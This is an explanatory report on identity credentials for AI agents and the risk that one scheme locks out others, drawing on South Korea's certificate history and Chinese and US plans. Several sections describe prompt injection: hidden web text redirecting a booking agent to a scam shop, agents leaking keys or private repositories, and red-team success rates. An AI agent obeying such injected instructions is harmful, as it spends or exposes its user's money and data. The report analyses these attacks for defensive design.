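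| Deployment in late 2026 | individual drafts, although some companies already issue certificates to agents | OAuth is in wide use; verifiable delegation to strangers is still a proposal | Web Bot Auth is a working-group draft with early industry support; Google and Visa have published payment protocols | prototypes and demonstrations |

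## What can an agent's credential prove, and which attacks would it leave open?

If rail.example accepts credentials from agents, it can reject a program that only pretends to work for Ana. The credential can also tie the purchase to her and limit what the agent may spend. But an attacker who can influence the agent doesn't need to forge anything, because the agent will sign what the attacker wants.

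### What a credential adds

An impostor can copy the name of Ana's agent but can't produce its signatures. Shared API keys don't offer this protection, and they often leak. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked passwords, keys and other secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. That same year, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, partly by using AI tools on those computers to search for them.

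Separate credentials also let a company stop one agent without stopping the rest. If 50 agents share an API key and one is faulty, cancelling the key stops all 50, so the company may hesitate and leave the faulty agent running.

A credential can also carry a spending limit for others to enforce, which is safer than relying on the agent to enforce it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten leading models to bypass their users' policies and lift spending caps.

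Ganesan's proposal would give investigators a better record of what an agent did. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys and records every request it signs or refuses. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. After a disputed purchase, an investigator could see which agent made it, on whose authority, and whether a person approved it. The record is weaker for actions that need no credential, such as changing a file on the same computer, because it then depends on reports from the software that runs the agent.

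### A hijacked agent signs correctly

Suppose Ana's agent looks for advice on a travel forum, where a scammer has posted a message in white text on a white background. The message tells AI agents that rail.example has closed and that they should book at rail-deals.example. A language model receives its instructions and the pages it reads as one stream of text, and may follow an instruction from either. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows the scammer's instruction and pays him 95 euros for a worthless ticket.

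*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises this kind of attack: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The credential works properly throughout, because the key is correct, the price is under 100 euros and the permission has not expired.

The result is the same as when malware changed the payee on a Korean customer's transfer, but this attack is easier. The criminal in Korea had to install malware on the customer's computer, while Ana's scammer only has to put text where agents will read it. A separate display could have shown the Korean customer the true payee, but Ana may not be looking at any screen when her agent pays.

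In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in version 0.2 of Google's payments protocol. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They could not find a complete public deployment, so they built a test system and ran attacks that covered all eight. An attacker could leave the signatures alone and manipulate the product data, tools or messages that shaped the purchase beforehand. The tests showed that these attacks are possible, but did not measure how often they would work against a finished product.

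If Ana approves the final purchase herself, she sees it on a screen that no language model controls and can notice an unfamiliar shop. If she has left, only the conditions she set earlier protect her. A condition that names rail.example would block the scam, but it would also prevent the agent from looking for a cheaper ticket elsewhere.

### How often does prompt injection work?

Published success rates for attacks range from zero to more than 95%. Much of the variation comes from how many attempts attackers get and whether they can learn from failures.

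Some recent results are encouraging. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. Anthropic found no successful attacks on its later model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Results averaged over many models are worse. In *INFUSE* (2026), which includes some older models, attackers compromised 19.6% of the runs they attacked.

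Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

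The best evidence about ordinary websites comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI search company Perplexity and two universities. It includes 32,187 web pages built around injections that a browser agent had come across on live sites. Used as found, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker rewrote them after each failure, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. Attacks that had to change something in an application were harder, succeeding 7.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5. Those results are more relevant to Ana because a purchase, unlike a misleading summary, changes something.

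Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested a stronger attacker at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). In one of their 100 scenarios, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent enter false readings in a health tracker. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. They succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and in 90% to 99% against six other models. When weaker models did the attacking, Gemini 4 Argon resisted nearly every attack for 150 attempts.

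These tests probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google runs outside the model, and an agent may follow a harmless-looking instruction more readily than an order to pay a stranger. But a scammer does not need a high success rate. If a hidden instruction works on 0.5% of visits and 100,000 agents read the page, it hijacks 500 of them. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler has already found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments.

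Filters help, but they also block harmless pages. The best general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues tried as a detector wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. Their own small detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of ordinary web pages. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 pages for one job has roughly a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. It therefore seems safer to assume that attackers will hijack some agents, and to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

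### Who should hold the key?

An agent that can read its own private key can be tricked into sending it to an attacker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that many software frameworks still tell developers to store API keys unencrypted in environment variables, which are settings that the agent's program can read. According to *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), an agent framework called OpenClaw lost private keys in under five minutes in early 2026 because of instructions in an email. The agent copied the keys itself, whereas thieves in Korea needed malware to copy a customer's key file.

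One remedy is to keep the key in a security chip, as Estonia's identity cards do. The attacker then can't extract the key, but a hijacked agent can still use the chip to sign, as malware could with a Korean bank token.

Ganesan's authenticator combines such a chip with a different key for each service. The software around the model, not the model, tells the authenticator which site the agent has reached, much as a browser does for FIDO keys. If a scammer lures the agent to a copy of a shop where Ana already has an account, the agent has no key for the false address. This helps less with new shops, because someone has to approve a new key for rail.example, and a convincing fake could get one approved at that step. The authenticator also tries to sign only for programs it started, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so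 nobody knows how well it works in practice.

A separate service can hold the key instead. In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the agent asks a program called a broker to send a particular request. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the secret to it and sends it on. The agent gets the result without ever having the secret.

| Where is the key? | Can a hijacked agent leak it? | What can the attacker do? |
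|---|---|---|
| in a file or the agent's memory | yes | use it from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it |
| in a chip | no | get signatures while controlling the agent |
| with a separate service | no | make requests that the service's rules allow |

The separate service looks best for Ana because it can also enforce her 100-euro limit. But a service that holds keys for many agents is a more valuable target than one agent's chip, and its rules are useful only if they are narrow.

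Narrow rules would have helped in a 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub. An attacker put instructions in a public project, and an agent that read them copied material from the user's private projects into public view. The agent had a single token that gave it access to everything the user could reach. Ganesan judges that the authenticator would have blocked thefts of stored keys, as in the Nx case, but would only have contained the GitHub attack, because the agent could still have misused any project its permission covered.

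### What can change behind a certificate?

A certificate links a name to a key, but the company running the agent can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it new tools without changing the key. Otsuka and colleagues therefore give the trained model, the configured agent and the running program separate identities. A certificate for the running program does not prove which model or instructions it uses.

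The company can also run hundreds of copies of an agent with the same key. Ganesan includes a counter that must rise with every signature. If a thief copies the key and both copies of the key are used, the numbers eventually conflict and the shop revokes the key. The counter would not reveal copies of an agent that take turns using the same authenticator, because the numbers would still rise in order.

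*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats a change of model or instructions as a reason to revoke the credential. Hardware can enforce part of this. In the strictest version of Ganesan's design, a cloud computer's hardware releases the key only if a fingerprint of the agent's software matches the expected one. This check would catch an altered program but not prompt injection, which changes only the text the program reads.

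How much this matters depends on what the issuer claims. A bank can keep changing its website without getting a new certificate because the certificate only identifies whose site it is. Similarly, if rail.example uses a credential only to learn who is responsible for a purchase, it hardly needs to know which model Ana's agent runs. But if an issuer tests the agent and gives it a high trust level, the company could change the model the next day, and the rating would then describe the old version. Issuers can therefore certify who is responsible for an agent more reliably than how well it behaves.

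### Authority should shrink at each step

Suppose Ana's agent asks one agent to search for fares and another to make the booking. Each should get only what its part of the job requires:

| Agent | What it may do | Spending limit | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | search, and buy one ticket from Lyon to Turin | 100 euros | midnight |
| search agent | look up fares | nothing | 18:00 |
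| booking agent | buy the chosen ticket at rail.example | 84 euros | 18:10 |

If the search agent had all of Ana's authority, hidden text on a fare site could make it buy the scammer's ticket. If it only had permission to search, it could still return false information, but a payment company that checked the agent's credential would refuse the payment.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) formally states the rule that an agent cannot pass on more permissions, money or time than it has, and that the budgets it hands out cannot add up to more than it has left. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), software outside the agents calculates these limits, because a hijacked agent could otherwise set its own.

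Authority can also grow by accident when the second agent has its own powers. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The first agent is only allowed to read, but it passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that restriction. The finance agent has a valid payment credential and pays. Security engineers call the finance agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate powers for someone who has no right to them. The bank could have stopped the payment only if the request had arrived with the user's original read-only permission attached.

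*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues formally that delegation cannot increase authority if every handoff only narrows it and someone checks the credential each time. The credential has to spell out its limits, because a label such as "travel" could mean many things, and the service checking the credential has to understand those limits. These checks can be fast. The paper cites a system that took about 0.22 milliseconds to verify each step in a test on 5,400 generated delegation chains.

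Narrowing an agent's permission does not by itself protect a shared budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that two agents can hold the same narrow permission even though only one of them is allowed to use it, so the payment company still has to keep a running total of spending.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the value of narrowing by assuming an 8% chance at each handoff that an agent asks for more authority than it should have. Without narrowing, agents exceed their authority on 8% of tasks with one handoff and 48.7% of tasks with eight. If narrowing catches 95% of the excessive requests, the figure for eight handoffs falls to about 3.2%. The calculation treats handoffs as independent, which is too optimistic if one attacker controls the text that every agent reads. It also leaves out misunderstandings,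 such as when an agent stays within Ana's limits but buys her a ticket for the wrong day.

### Agents act faster than people can stop them

Suppose Ana notices something odd and cancels her agent's permission, but services take up to a minute to stop accepting its credential. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the possible damage as the agent's speed multiplied by the time the credential remains usable. In that minute, a person clicking once a second could make 60 more requests, while an agent making 100 requests a second could make 6,000.

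In Parakhin's simulations, telling every service at once that a credential had been revoked still let 500 requests through, because the message took five time steps to arrive. A credential that stopped working after 50 uses allowed at most 50 requests, however fast the agent was. A limit on uses therefore suits fast agents better than a limit on time. But at that speed, an agent that reads thousands of records would have to renew a 50-use credential every half second. It would need a higher limit, and its owner would have to accept more risk. The simulations also count requests rather than harm, and 6,000 fare searches may do less damage than a single bank transfer.

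Revoking an agent's permission does not undo what the agent has already started. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a queued message may go out after its approval is no longer valid, so services should check again just before they act. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, at common law, people who have presented an agent as authorised remain bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith without notice of the revocation. Ana could therefore owe rail.example for a ticket that her agent bought after she cancelled its permission.

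### How far does the Korean comparison hold?

Korea's experience with stolen keys and deceptive screens applies almost directly to agents. If an agent keeps its key in a readable file, the key is as easy to copy as a bank customer's was, and a signature made by a compromised machine is no better evidence of what its owner wanted than it was in Korea.

However, the harm from each theft should be easier to limit with agents. Korean customers renewed their certificates once a year and used the same one at many sites, partly because people would not put up with renewing dozens of certificates every day. Software can handle those renewals, so an agent could use a separate, short-lived key for each site. A thief who stole one might be able to use it for an hour at one shop, whereas a stolen Korean certificate could work for months at banks, brokers and government offices. Many developers do not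 yet use short-lived keys. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to tools, in which 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

People still have to decide what the limits should be, which is no easier than before. South warns that users may approve requests reflexively. To avoid this, Ganesan would ask only about actions that the user has listed as risky, but says researchers still need to test whether people read even those prompts carefully. A Korean customer at least typed in the payee and the amount herself, whereas Ana may first see the name rail-deals.example on her card statement.

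## Are agent identity schemes heading for the same lock-in and single points of failure?

South Korea's certificate was hard to escape because a regulator made it compulsory and because the software used with it worked in only one browser. In late 2026, agent credentials are generally neither compulsory nor tied to one browser. But China plans to make an identity code for agents mandatory, and a few private companies are well placed to reject agents whose credentials they don't recognise. Even without lock-in, a single point of failure could appear if many issuers relied on the same software.

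### China's identity codes

In June 2026 China's standards administration announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents from different companies should identify themselves, find one another and work together. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the aim is a single identity framework for all agents, which should also make them cheaper to develop.

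An official explanation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), describes roughly this procedure:

1. A company registers its agent with an "identity registration service provider".
2. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, allocates a code that belongs to that agent alone, and issues credentials.
3. Before two agents deal with each other, each authenticates the other.
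4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity.

The ministry does not name the providers or say how many there will be, and whether the system has a single point of failure depends largely on their number. An intruder at a sole provider could impersonate any registered agent in the country, while a system with several competing providers would look more like the web's. The ministry describes the allocation as central, which suggests there will be few providers.

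Registration has started on a small scale. 证券时报's *给“AI”发身份证 国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, a July report in a Chinese financial newspaper, describes a first batch of just over 2,000 codes for agents in key industries. It also says the organisers plan Russian and Arabic versions of the standards and want to work with the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and other regions to promote them worldwide.

For now, companies don't have to follow the documents. Chinese standards labelled GB are binding, those labelled GB/T are recommended, and those labelled GB/Z are only guidance. But the standards administration intends to make the identity-code standards mandatory once pilot users have tested them and given enough feedback, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, warns that all agents operating in China may soon need a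 code.

Officials are already encouraging companies to adopt the standards. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* reports that 27 organisations, including Huawei and China Telecom, became the first pilot users in December 2025. In May 2026, three government bodies, including the internet regulator, called for wider use of key national standards for agents.

South Korea took a similar path. Its financial supervisor only recommended the accredited certificate in its 2002 plan, but a rule making it compulsory took effect less than five years later. China may also have a closer precedent in its humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a new specification that requires every humanoid robot to have a 29-digit identity code, though the specification may not be legally binding.

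A compulsory code would still be less restrictive than Korea's compulsory certificate. China could require every agent to have a code but let companies prove it with a certificate, a token or something newer. The plan SESEC describes covers the identity codes, and the documents cover credentials and authentication in a separate part. But the provider that allocates the code also issues the credentials. If only one or two providers can allocate codes, companies may have little choice of credential even if the law lets them choose.

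Foreigners would probably be the first to notice a mandate. Suppose Ana's agent, run by a French company, tries to buy a train ticket from a Chinese railway. If the railway is allowed to deal only with agents that have a Chinese code, the French company has to register in China or give up. Chinese fans of a Korean television drama had much the same trouble in 2014, when Korean shops asked them for a certificate.

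### American and Korean plans

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a defence conference that the government had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity across agencies. He wanted agencies to "start with a common identity system". PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate and reports that Cossa's office planned to start pilots in the fall.

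Cossa was talking only about the government's own systems. Intelligence agencies can agree on one credential more easily than the rest of the economy because they control both the agents and the services that accept them. But with a shared credential, one flaw could still let an impostor into several agencies at once.

For everyone else, NIST, the US standards institute, is considering existing standards. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists six, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. A company can use SPIFFE to identify its own running programs. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, such as what information is essential for identifying an agent. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

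In its August post, NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. It considers consumer agents a harder case than companies' internal ones, because a shop has little or no control over the agent's identity and may mistake it for a person. It expects people to keep giving agents their own passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Korea's experience supports this, since some people who found the certificate too difficult had relatives use one for them.

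*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. Neither post is binding. Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners also recommends a distinct identity for every agent, according to Enterprise Security Tech, but any of the designs that engineers have proposed can provide one.

In South Korea, the organisations behind the old certificate are now working on agents. *AI 에이전트 신원과 권한 어떻게 검증?* (방, 2026) describes a September workshop that drew about 300 people. Its hosts included KISA, which ran the national root, and the clearing institute that issued the banking certificates. Speakers discussed how to check whom an agent acts for and how much authority it has, and how agents might handle financial transactions. The article reports no plan to make a credential compulsory.

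Some Korean companies have gone further than the government. *김태진 라온시큐어 CTO "에이전트 생성 즉시 DID 기반 고유 식별자 발급* (김, 2026) is an interview with Kim Tae-jin, the technology chief of the security company RaonSecure. His company plans to give each agent a decentralised identifier as soon as someone creates it. The agent would have to go through a gateway to reach data or another system, and the gateway would block it if it exceeded its authority.

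Kim argues that common standards would let developers who are not security experts reach a reasonable level of security by following the rules, and would let security companies test every product against the same criteria. Many developers do need this help, but the gateway he describes could become a single point of failure inside a company. An outage or a mistaken rule there would stop every agent that depends on it.

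Since 2014, South Korea's electronic finance law has barred the authorities from forcing companies to use a particular technology. This would presumably also stop the regulator from imposing one agent credential on banks.

None of these measures requires agents in general to carry one particular credential. Among these three countries, China comes closest to a mandate, with its stated intention to make its codes compulsory, though a government elsewhere may have gone further.

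### Companies that could refuse an agent

Even without a legal mandate, a company can make its credential hard to avoid if it controls agents' access to enough services. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, and Visa vets the agents in its shopping programme. A company that makes a popular AI model could restrict its agents to services that accept its credential, and a cloud company could do the same for agents that run on its machines.

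Alibaba Cloud already combines several of these roles. According to *My agents*, its instructions for developers, anyone who wants a trusted identity for an agent must register it in the company's console, pass an identity check and show control of an internet domain before receiving a certificate. Software cannot complete the registration. This is little trouble for a shop with one permanent customer-service agent, but it does not suit a company that starts thousands of agents a day, unless they all share one registration.

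Such a service controls access only when other people stop admitting agents without it. Suppose 1,000 agents visit rail.example each day, and 970 carry a signature that the site's content network recognises. Of the other 30, 20 are copying the site's prices and 10 are trying to buy tickets. If the site blocks all 30, it stops the 20 copying its prices and loses at most ten sales. Many owners would accept that, and some would never know about it, because the network might block the 30 by default.

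The developer behind those ten buyers then finds that thousands of other shops have made the same choice, so it is sensible to adopt the recognised signature. That leaves even fewer legitimate agents without it. Korean banks treated Firefox users in much the same way, and each bank's decision also looked reasonable on its own.

Web Bot Auth is much more open than Korea's system, in which an issuer needed a minister's approval. Operators publish their own keys, so they can start signing requests without anyone's permission. Any website or competitor of Cloudflare can check the signatures. Each website decides whom to admit and can keep serving unsigned visitors.

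The reply is convincing about the format, but an open format does not guarantee open access. Korean certificates also used a published international format, X.509, but banks accepted certificates from only a short list of issuers. A content network could likewise accept everyone's signature as technically valid and still admit only operators on its own list of approved agents. Small operators and newcomers would then have to persuade the company that maintains the list to add them.

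Card companies can also apply pressure because they help decide who pays for fraud. They have done this with 3-D Secure, which has the cardholder's bank confirm an online payment. A shop that uses it can usually pass the cost of a fraudulent purchase to that bank. Visa and its competitors could offer shops similar protection for purchases by approved agents. The credential would remain optional, but a shop that accepted other agents would take on fraud losses it could avoid.

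Private gatekeepers have two advantages over a state mandate. A shop can switch to another content network, and an agent that one card company rejects may be able to pay with a different card or by bank transfer. But Korea's law barred certificate authorities from turning applicants away without good reason, while a company that vets agents may have no such duty beyond ordinary competition law. Outside China, lock-in seems more likely to come from private concentration than from a state mandate, but nobody can tell how far it has gone without knowing how many sites refuse agents that carry some other valid credential.

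### The monoculture argument

Part of the case against a common credential comes from an older argument about software. In 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft's dominance of personal computing. Peter Gutmann, one of the seven, later suspected that Comodo had been too big for browser makers to remove.

All large programs have flaws. If nearly every computer runs the same program, an attack that works on one works on nearly all of them, and each captured computer can help attack others. Farmers who plant a single variety take a similar risk, because one disease can destroy the whole crop.

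Geer and his co-authors also connected monoculture with lock-in. They argued that Microsoft had tied its applications closely to its operating system, which made it expensive for customers to leave. This also made the software more complicated, which tends to mean more flaws, so the same business strategy reduced both choice and security. Korean bank software fits this account well, since people who had to install it brought its flaws into ministries and defence companies.

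A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the report, but the technical objections to it are stronger reasons for caution. In 2009 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University pointed out that many attacks exploit bad settings rather than flaws in the code. A company can configure and monitor 1,000 identical computers more reliably than 1,000 different ones. Engineers can defend against attacks on the code itself by having each computer arrange the same program differently in memory, so that an attack written for one copy often fails on another.

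A monoculture can also be easier to repair. Estonia could fix hundreds of thousands of identity cards remotely because the cards had the same kind of chip and one authority was responsible for them. Korean banks and public bodies each distributed their own copies of the security software, and some copies were years out of date. Koreans therefore had the shared flaws of a monoculture without the quick central repair that can partly make up for them.

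This is a reason to separate the format of an agent's credential from its issuer. If all agents use one format, any shop can check any agent, and more experts will look for mistakes in the format. A shared format doesn't require a single issuer, since the web has one certificate format and many issuers. Whether having many issuers improves safety depends on what each one can do.

### One issuer or ten?

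Suppose each issuer of agent credentials has a 1% chance per year that an intruder takes control of it and can issue false credentials. The 1% is illustrative, because nobody knows the real risk. Suppose also, for now, that break-ins at different issuers are independent.

With a single issuer, there is a 1% chance each year that an intruder can impersonate every agent.

If each of ten issuers independently has a 1% chance of being taken over by an intruder in a given year, the chance that at least one is taken over is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If shops accept every issuer for every agent, as browsers mostly do for websites, an intruder who controls one issuer can impersonate any agent. Complete failure is then almost ten times as likely as with a single issuer. To be as safe as the single issuer, each of the ten would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.1%.

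Now suppose each issuer can vouch for only a tenth of the agents. The chance that intruders take over at least one issuer in a year is still 9.6%, but this usually affects only a tenth of the agents. The chance that they take over two or more in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that they take over all ten is negligible.

| Arrangement | Chance of some compromise in a year | Chance that every agent is exposed | Average share of agents exposed per year |
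|---|---|---|---|
| one issuer | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ten issuers, each accepted for every agent | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| ten issuers, each confined to a tenth of agents | 9.6% | practically zero | 1% |

As the last column shows, ten confined issuers expose as many agents on average as a single issuer does. They replace a rare disaster with more frequent, smaller failures. Over ten years, the chance of at least one compromise is about 63% with ten issuers and 9.6% with one, so a government that chose ten would probably have to explain a break-in sooner.

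Smaller failures are still preferable if the damage grows faster than the number of agents affected, which seems likely. When an intruder controls the only issuer, shops must either risk dealing with impostors or refuse every agent. If the issuer covers a tenth of agents, shops can refuse that tenth and keep serving the rest. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar within days partly because most of the web did not depend on it.

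But confinement works only if the shops enforce it. rail.example would have to know which issuer may vouch for Ana's agent and reject a credential from any other, even if its signature is valid. Chrome did this for Google's own sites in 2011. Confinement also makes outages harder to handle, because an agent whose issuer is offline can't get a credential from another one. The agent has to wait, or its operator has to tell every shop about the change of issuer without letting an intruder do the same.

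The calculation also treats the 1% as fixed. A single issuer could spend more on security than ten small ones, which might bring its risk well below 1%. But it would also attract more determined attackers, just as widely installed Korean programs attracted Lazarus.

### Ten issuers, one flaw

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the issuers are independent. Ten issuers may buy the same certificate software, store their keys in the same model of security chip or rent computers from the same cloud company. An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared component may be able to break into all ten.

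Suppose that half of each issuer's 1% risk comes from its own mistakes and the other half from one component that all ten share. Each year there is then a 0.5% chance that a shared flaw exposes every issuer together, and each issuer also has its own 0.5% risk. For the ten confined issuers, the result changes like this:

| Ten confined issuers | Chance of some compromise in a year | Chance that every agent is exposed |
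|---|---|---|
| independent | 9.6% | practically zero |
| half the risk from a shared component | 5.4% | 0.5% |

Break-ins become less frequent, so the system might look safer for years. But the chance of a complete failure rises from practically zero to one in 200 a year, which is half the chance with a single issuer. If all the risk came from the shared component, the ten issuers would be no safer than one.

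A shared component caused this kind of trouble in 2017, when the flaw in Infineon's software affected both Estonia's and Spain's identity cards. Counting issuers beforehand would not have revealed the shared dependency, because the two countries' cards had separate issuers.

Some agent identity schemes could have the same problem. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual proposal last updated in October, describes federated registries as an alternative to a single one. Its supporting material includes a list of hardware makers' certificate authorities, which software can use to check whether a key comes from a genuine security chip. The registries could therefore have different owners but all depend on the same few chipmakers.

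Agents can also share a model, even when their credentials come from different issuers. If a million agents with credentials from ten issuers all run the same model, hidden text that hijacks one may hijack many of the others, and every resulting payment will have a valid signature. Kurakin and colleagues found that models differed greatly in how well they resisted such attacks, so a mixture of models would limit some of the damage, but shops can't create that mixture by accepting more issuers.

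### Which Korean conditions do agents face?

| Condition in South Korea | Agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| a regulator made one credential compulsory | absent in China, the United States and South Korea, but China plans to require an identity code |
| the law gave one credential a privileged status | absent so far from these plans, because guidance cannot give a credential legal force |
| the state controlled the root | undecided in China, where it depends on who the registration providers are; absent from the American guidance for companies |
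| the software worked in only one browser | mostly absent, because developers can implement the main protocols on any system |
| sites saw no reason to serve people who used something else | undecided, and dependent on how many sites refuse unfamiliar agents |
| banks could pass many losses on to customers | undecided for purchases by hijacked agents |
| vendors and issuers had a business to protect | present, and growing |
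| one flaw could affect millions of people | present wherever agents share models, chips or software |

The browser problem is the least likely to return in its old form, because agents are ordinary software and their developers can add support for a second credential without asking users to install anything. A shop might take longer, because it has to change its software and decide which new issuers to trust.

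Who pays for losses is a more worrying question because it is easy to postpone. If Ana bears the loss whenever her agent's signature is valid, the shop and the issuer have little reason to replace a weak credential, and the companies selling it have a strong reason to defend it. A card company or issuer that had to refund her would want to know which credentials fail and would be more willing to drop them. Korean courts and regulators left much of the loss with customers while the certificate spread, but no comparable practice has formed yet for agents.

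## Which rules could keep the security gain without the lock-in?

Leaving agent credentials entirely to the market also has problems, because careless companies can undercut careful ones. Suppose one company checks its customers' identities, gives each agent a separate key and pays for a well-run issuer, at a total cost of 2 euros per agent per month. Its competitor does none of this. Shops accept both companies' agents, because turning one away loses a sale today, while a weak credential may never cause a dispute. The careful company then has to charge more, while shops and strangers pay for much of the harm the careless company's agents do.

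A mandate can end this by making every company meet the same minimum standard. It can also get companies to adopt a credential at the same time, which helps because a credential is of little use until many shops accept it. South Korea's mandate did both, but it also fixed the technology and the list of issuers for years.

### Require an outcome and leave the method open

A law could require any shop that takes an order from an agent to be able to prove that the principal authorised the order and had not withdrawn that authority. Ana's signed mandate would qualify, and so would a delegated token or a method not yet invented. Korea moved in this direction in 2020, when it ended the accredited certificate's special status and let signing methods compete. If legislators had done so in 1999, supporters of a better method would not have had to wait for an amendment.

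Critics of such laws worry about fragmentation. If 1,000 shops each have to support four kinds of credential, somebody has to build and maintain 4,000 connections instead of 1,000. A shop that supports only one kind will turn away customers who have valid credentials of another kind. A payment company could check all four for the shops, but the shops would then depend on it.

Korea's experience suggests that governments can cause fragmentation too. The country's mobile ID has the same legal force as the physical card, but the newspaper ETNews reported in November 2026 that it was still a "half ID" online. One ministry handles identity documents and another body handles online identity checks. Their rules conflict, so people still have to prove who they are more than once. A bill that might connect the two systems was waiting in a parliamentary committee.

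Assurance would also be uneven, because a small shop can't judge whether an unfamiliar method is secure. A regulator could publish a list of methods it considers secure enough and let companies show that others are as secure. This would give shops a safe choice, though many would never look beyond the list.

A neutral law also doesn't give companies a reason to change. Most large Korean banks kept calling their security programs mandatory after the law stopped requiring them. But Yun and colleagues found that customers of two of these banks could log in without the programs.

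### Accredit issuers without shutting out the rest

Governments can approve issuers without denying legal effect to other credentials. In the Standards University article, Keechang Kim contrasts Korea's 1999 Act with US state laws, most of which follow a model act from the same year. Under the state laws, a court can't reject a signature merely because it is electronic, even if the method is unreliable. EU law has the same rule but gives some signatures a higher status.

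For agents, the higher status could carry a legal presumption. If an accredited issuer had named the company behind Ana's agent, rail.example would not have to prove in court that the agent was acting for that company. It could still accept a credential from another issuer, but would need its own evidence if someone disputed the connection. New issuers could then enter the market and build a record before paying for accreditation.

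The higher status can become compulsory in practice. Korean public institutions kept asking for the accredited certificate after 2015 because nothing else had the same legal standing. Public bodies should therefore have to accept any credential that meets a published level of security. The presumption should also end as soon as evidence emerges of a break-in at the issuer, since DigiNotar passed its last audit only three months before an intruder got in.

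Accredited issuers will object that they pay for audits while their competitors don't. Kim, by contrast, argues that governments should not interfere with industry standards for authentication at all. His own comparison doesn't support going that far, because the EU law he praises includes a category of signature that governments supervise.

### Confine each issuer and publish what it issues

Limiting which agents each certificate authority (CA) can certify would stop one careless CA from endangering every agent. For example, the company that runs Ana's agent could tell shops in advance which CA it uses.

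Issuers can also spread their own work across many separate CA certificates. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that CAs do this partly to limit the damage if something goes wrong with one. Hurst counted 340 CA certificates that used one common type of key, belonging to only eight companies. But each company runs its CA certificates with the same staff and controls, so dividing certificates within a company protects less well than using separate companies. The intruder at DigiNotar, for example, reached all eight of the company's CA servers.

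Public logs make wrongly issued credentials easier to find, and they help in other emergencies. When Google announced in December 2026 that Chrome would reject certain CA keys, Hurst used the logs to publish an estimate of the number of affected certificates the next day. If lists of agent credentials were private, a government might have to ask every issuer for its numbers to make a similar estimate.

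Companies have good reasons to object to publishing everything. If a carmaker started ten agents to buy lithium, its rivals could see them in the log. An entry for an agent that books appointments at a particular clinic could reveal that someone is ill. The logs would also grow quickly, since a million agents with certificates renewed every hour would produce 24 million entries a day.

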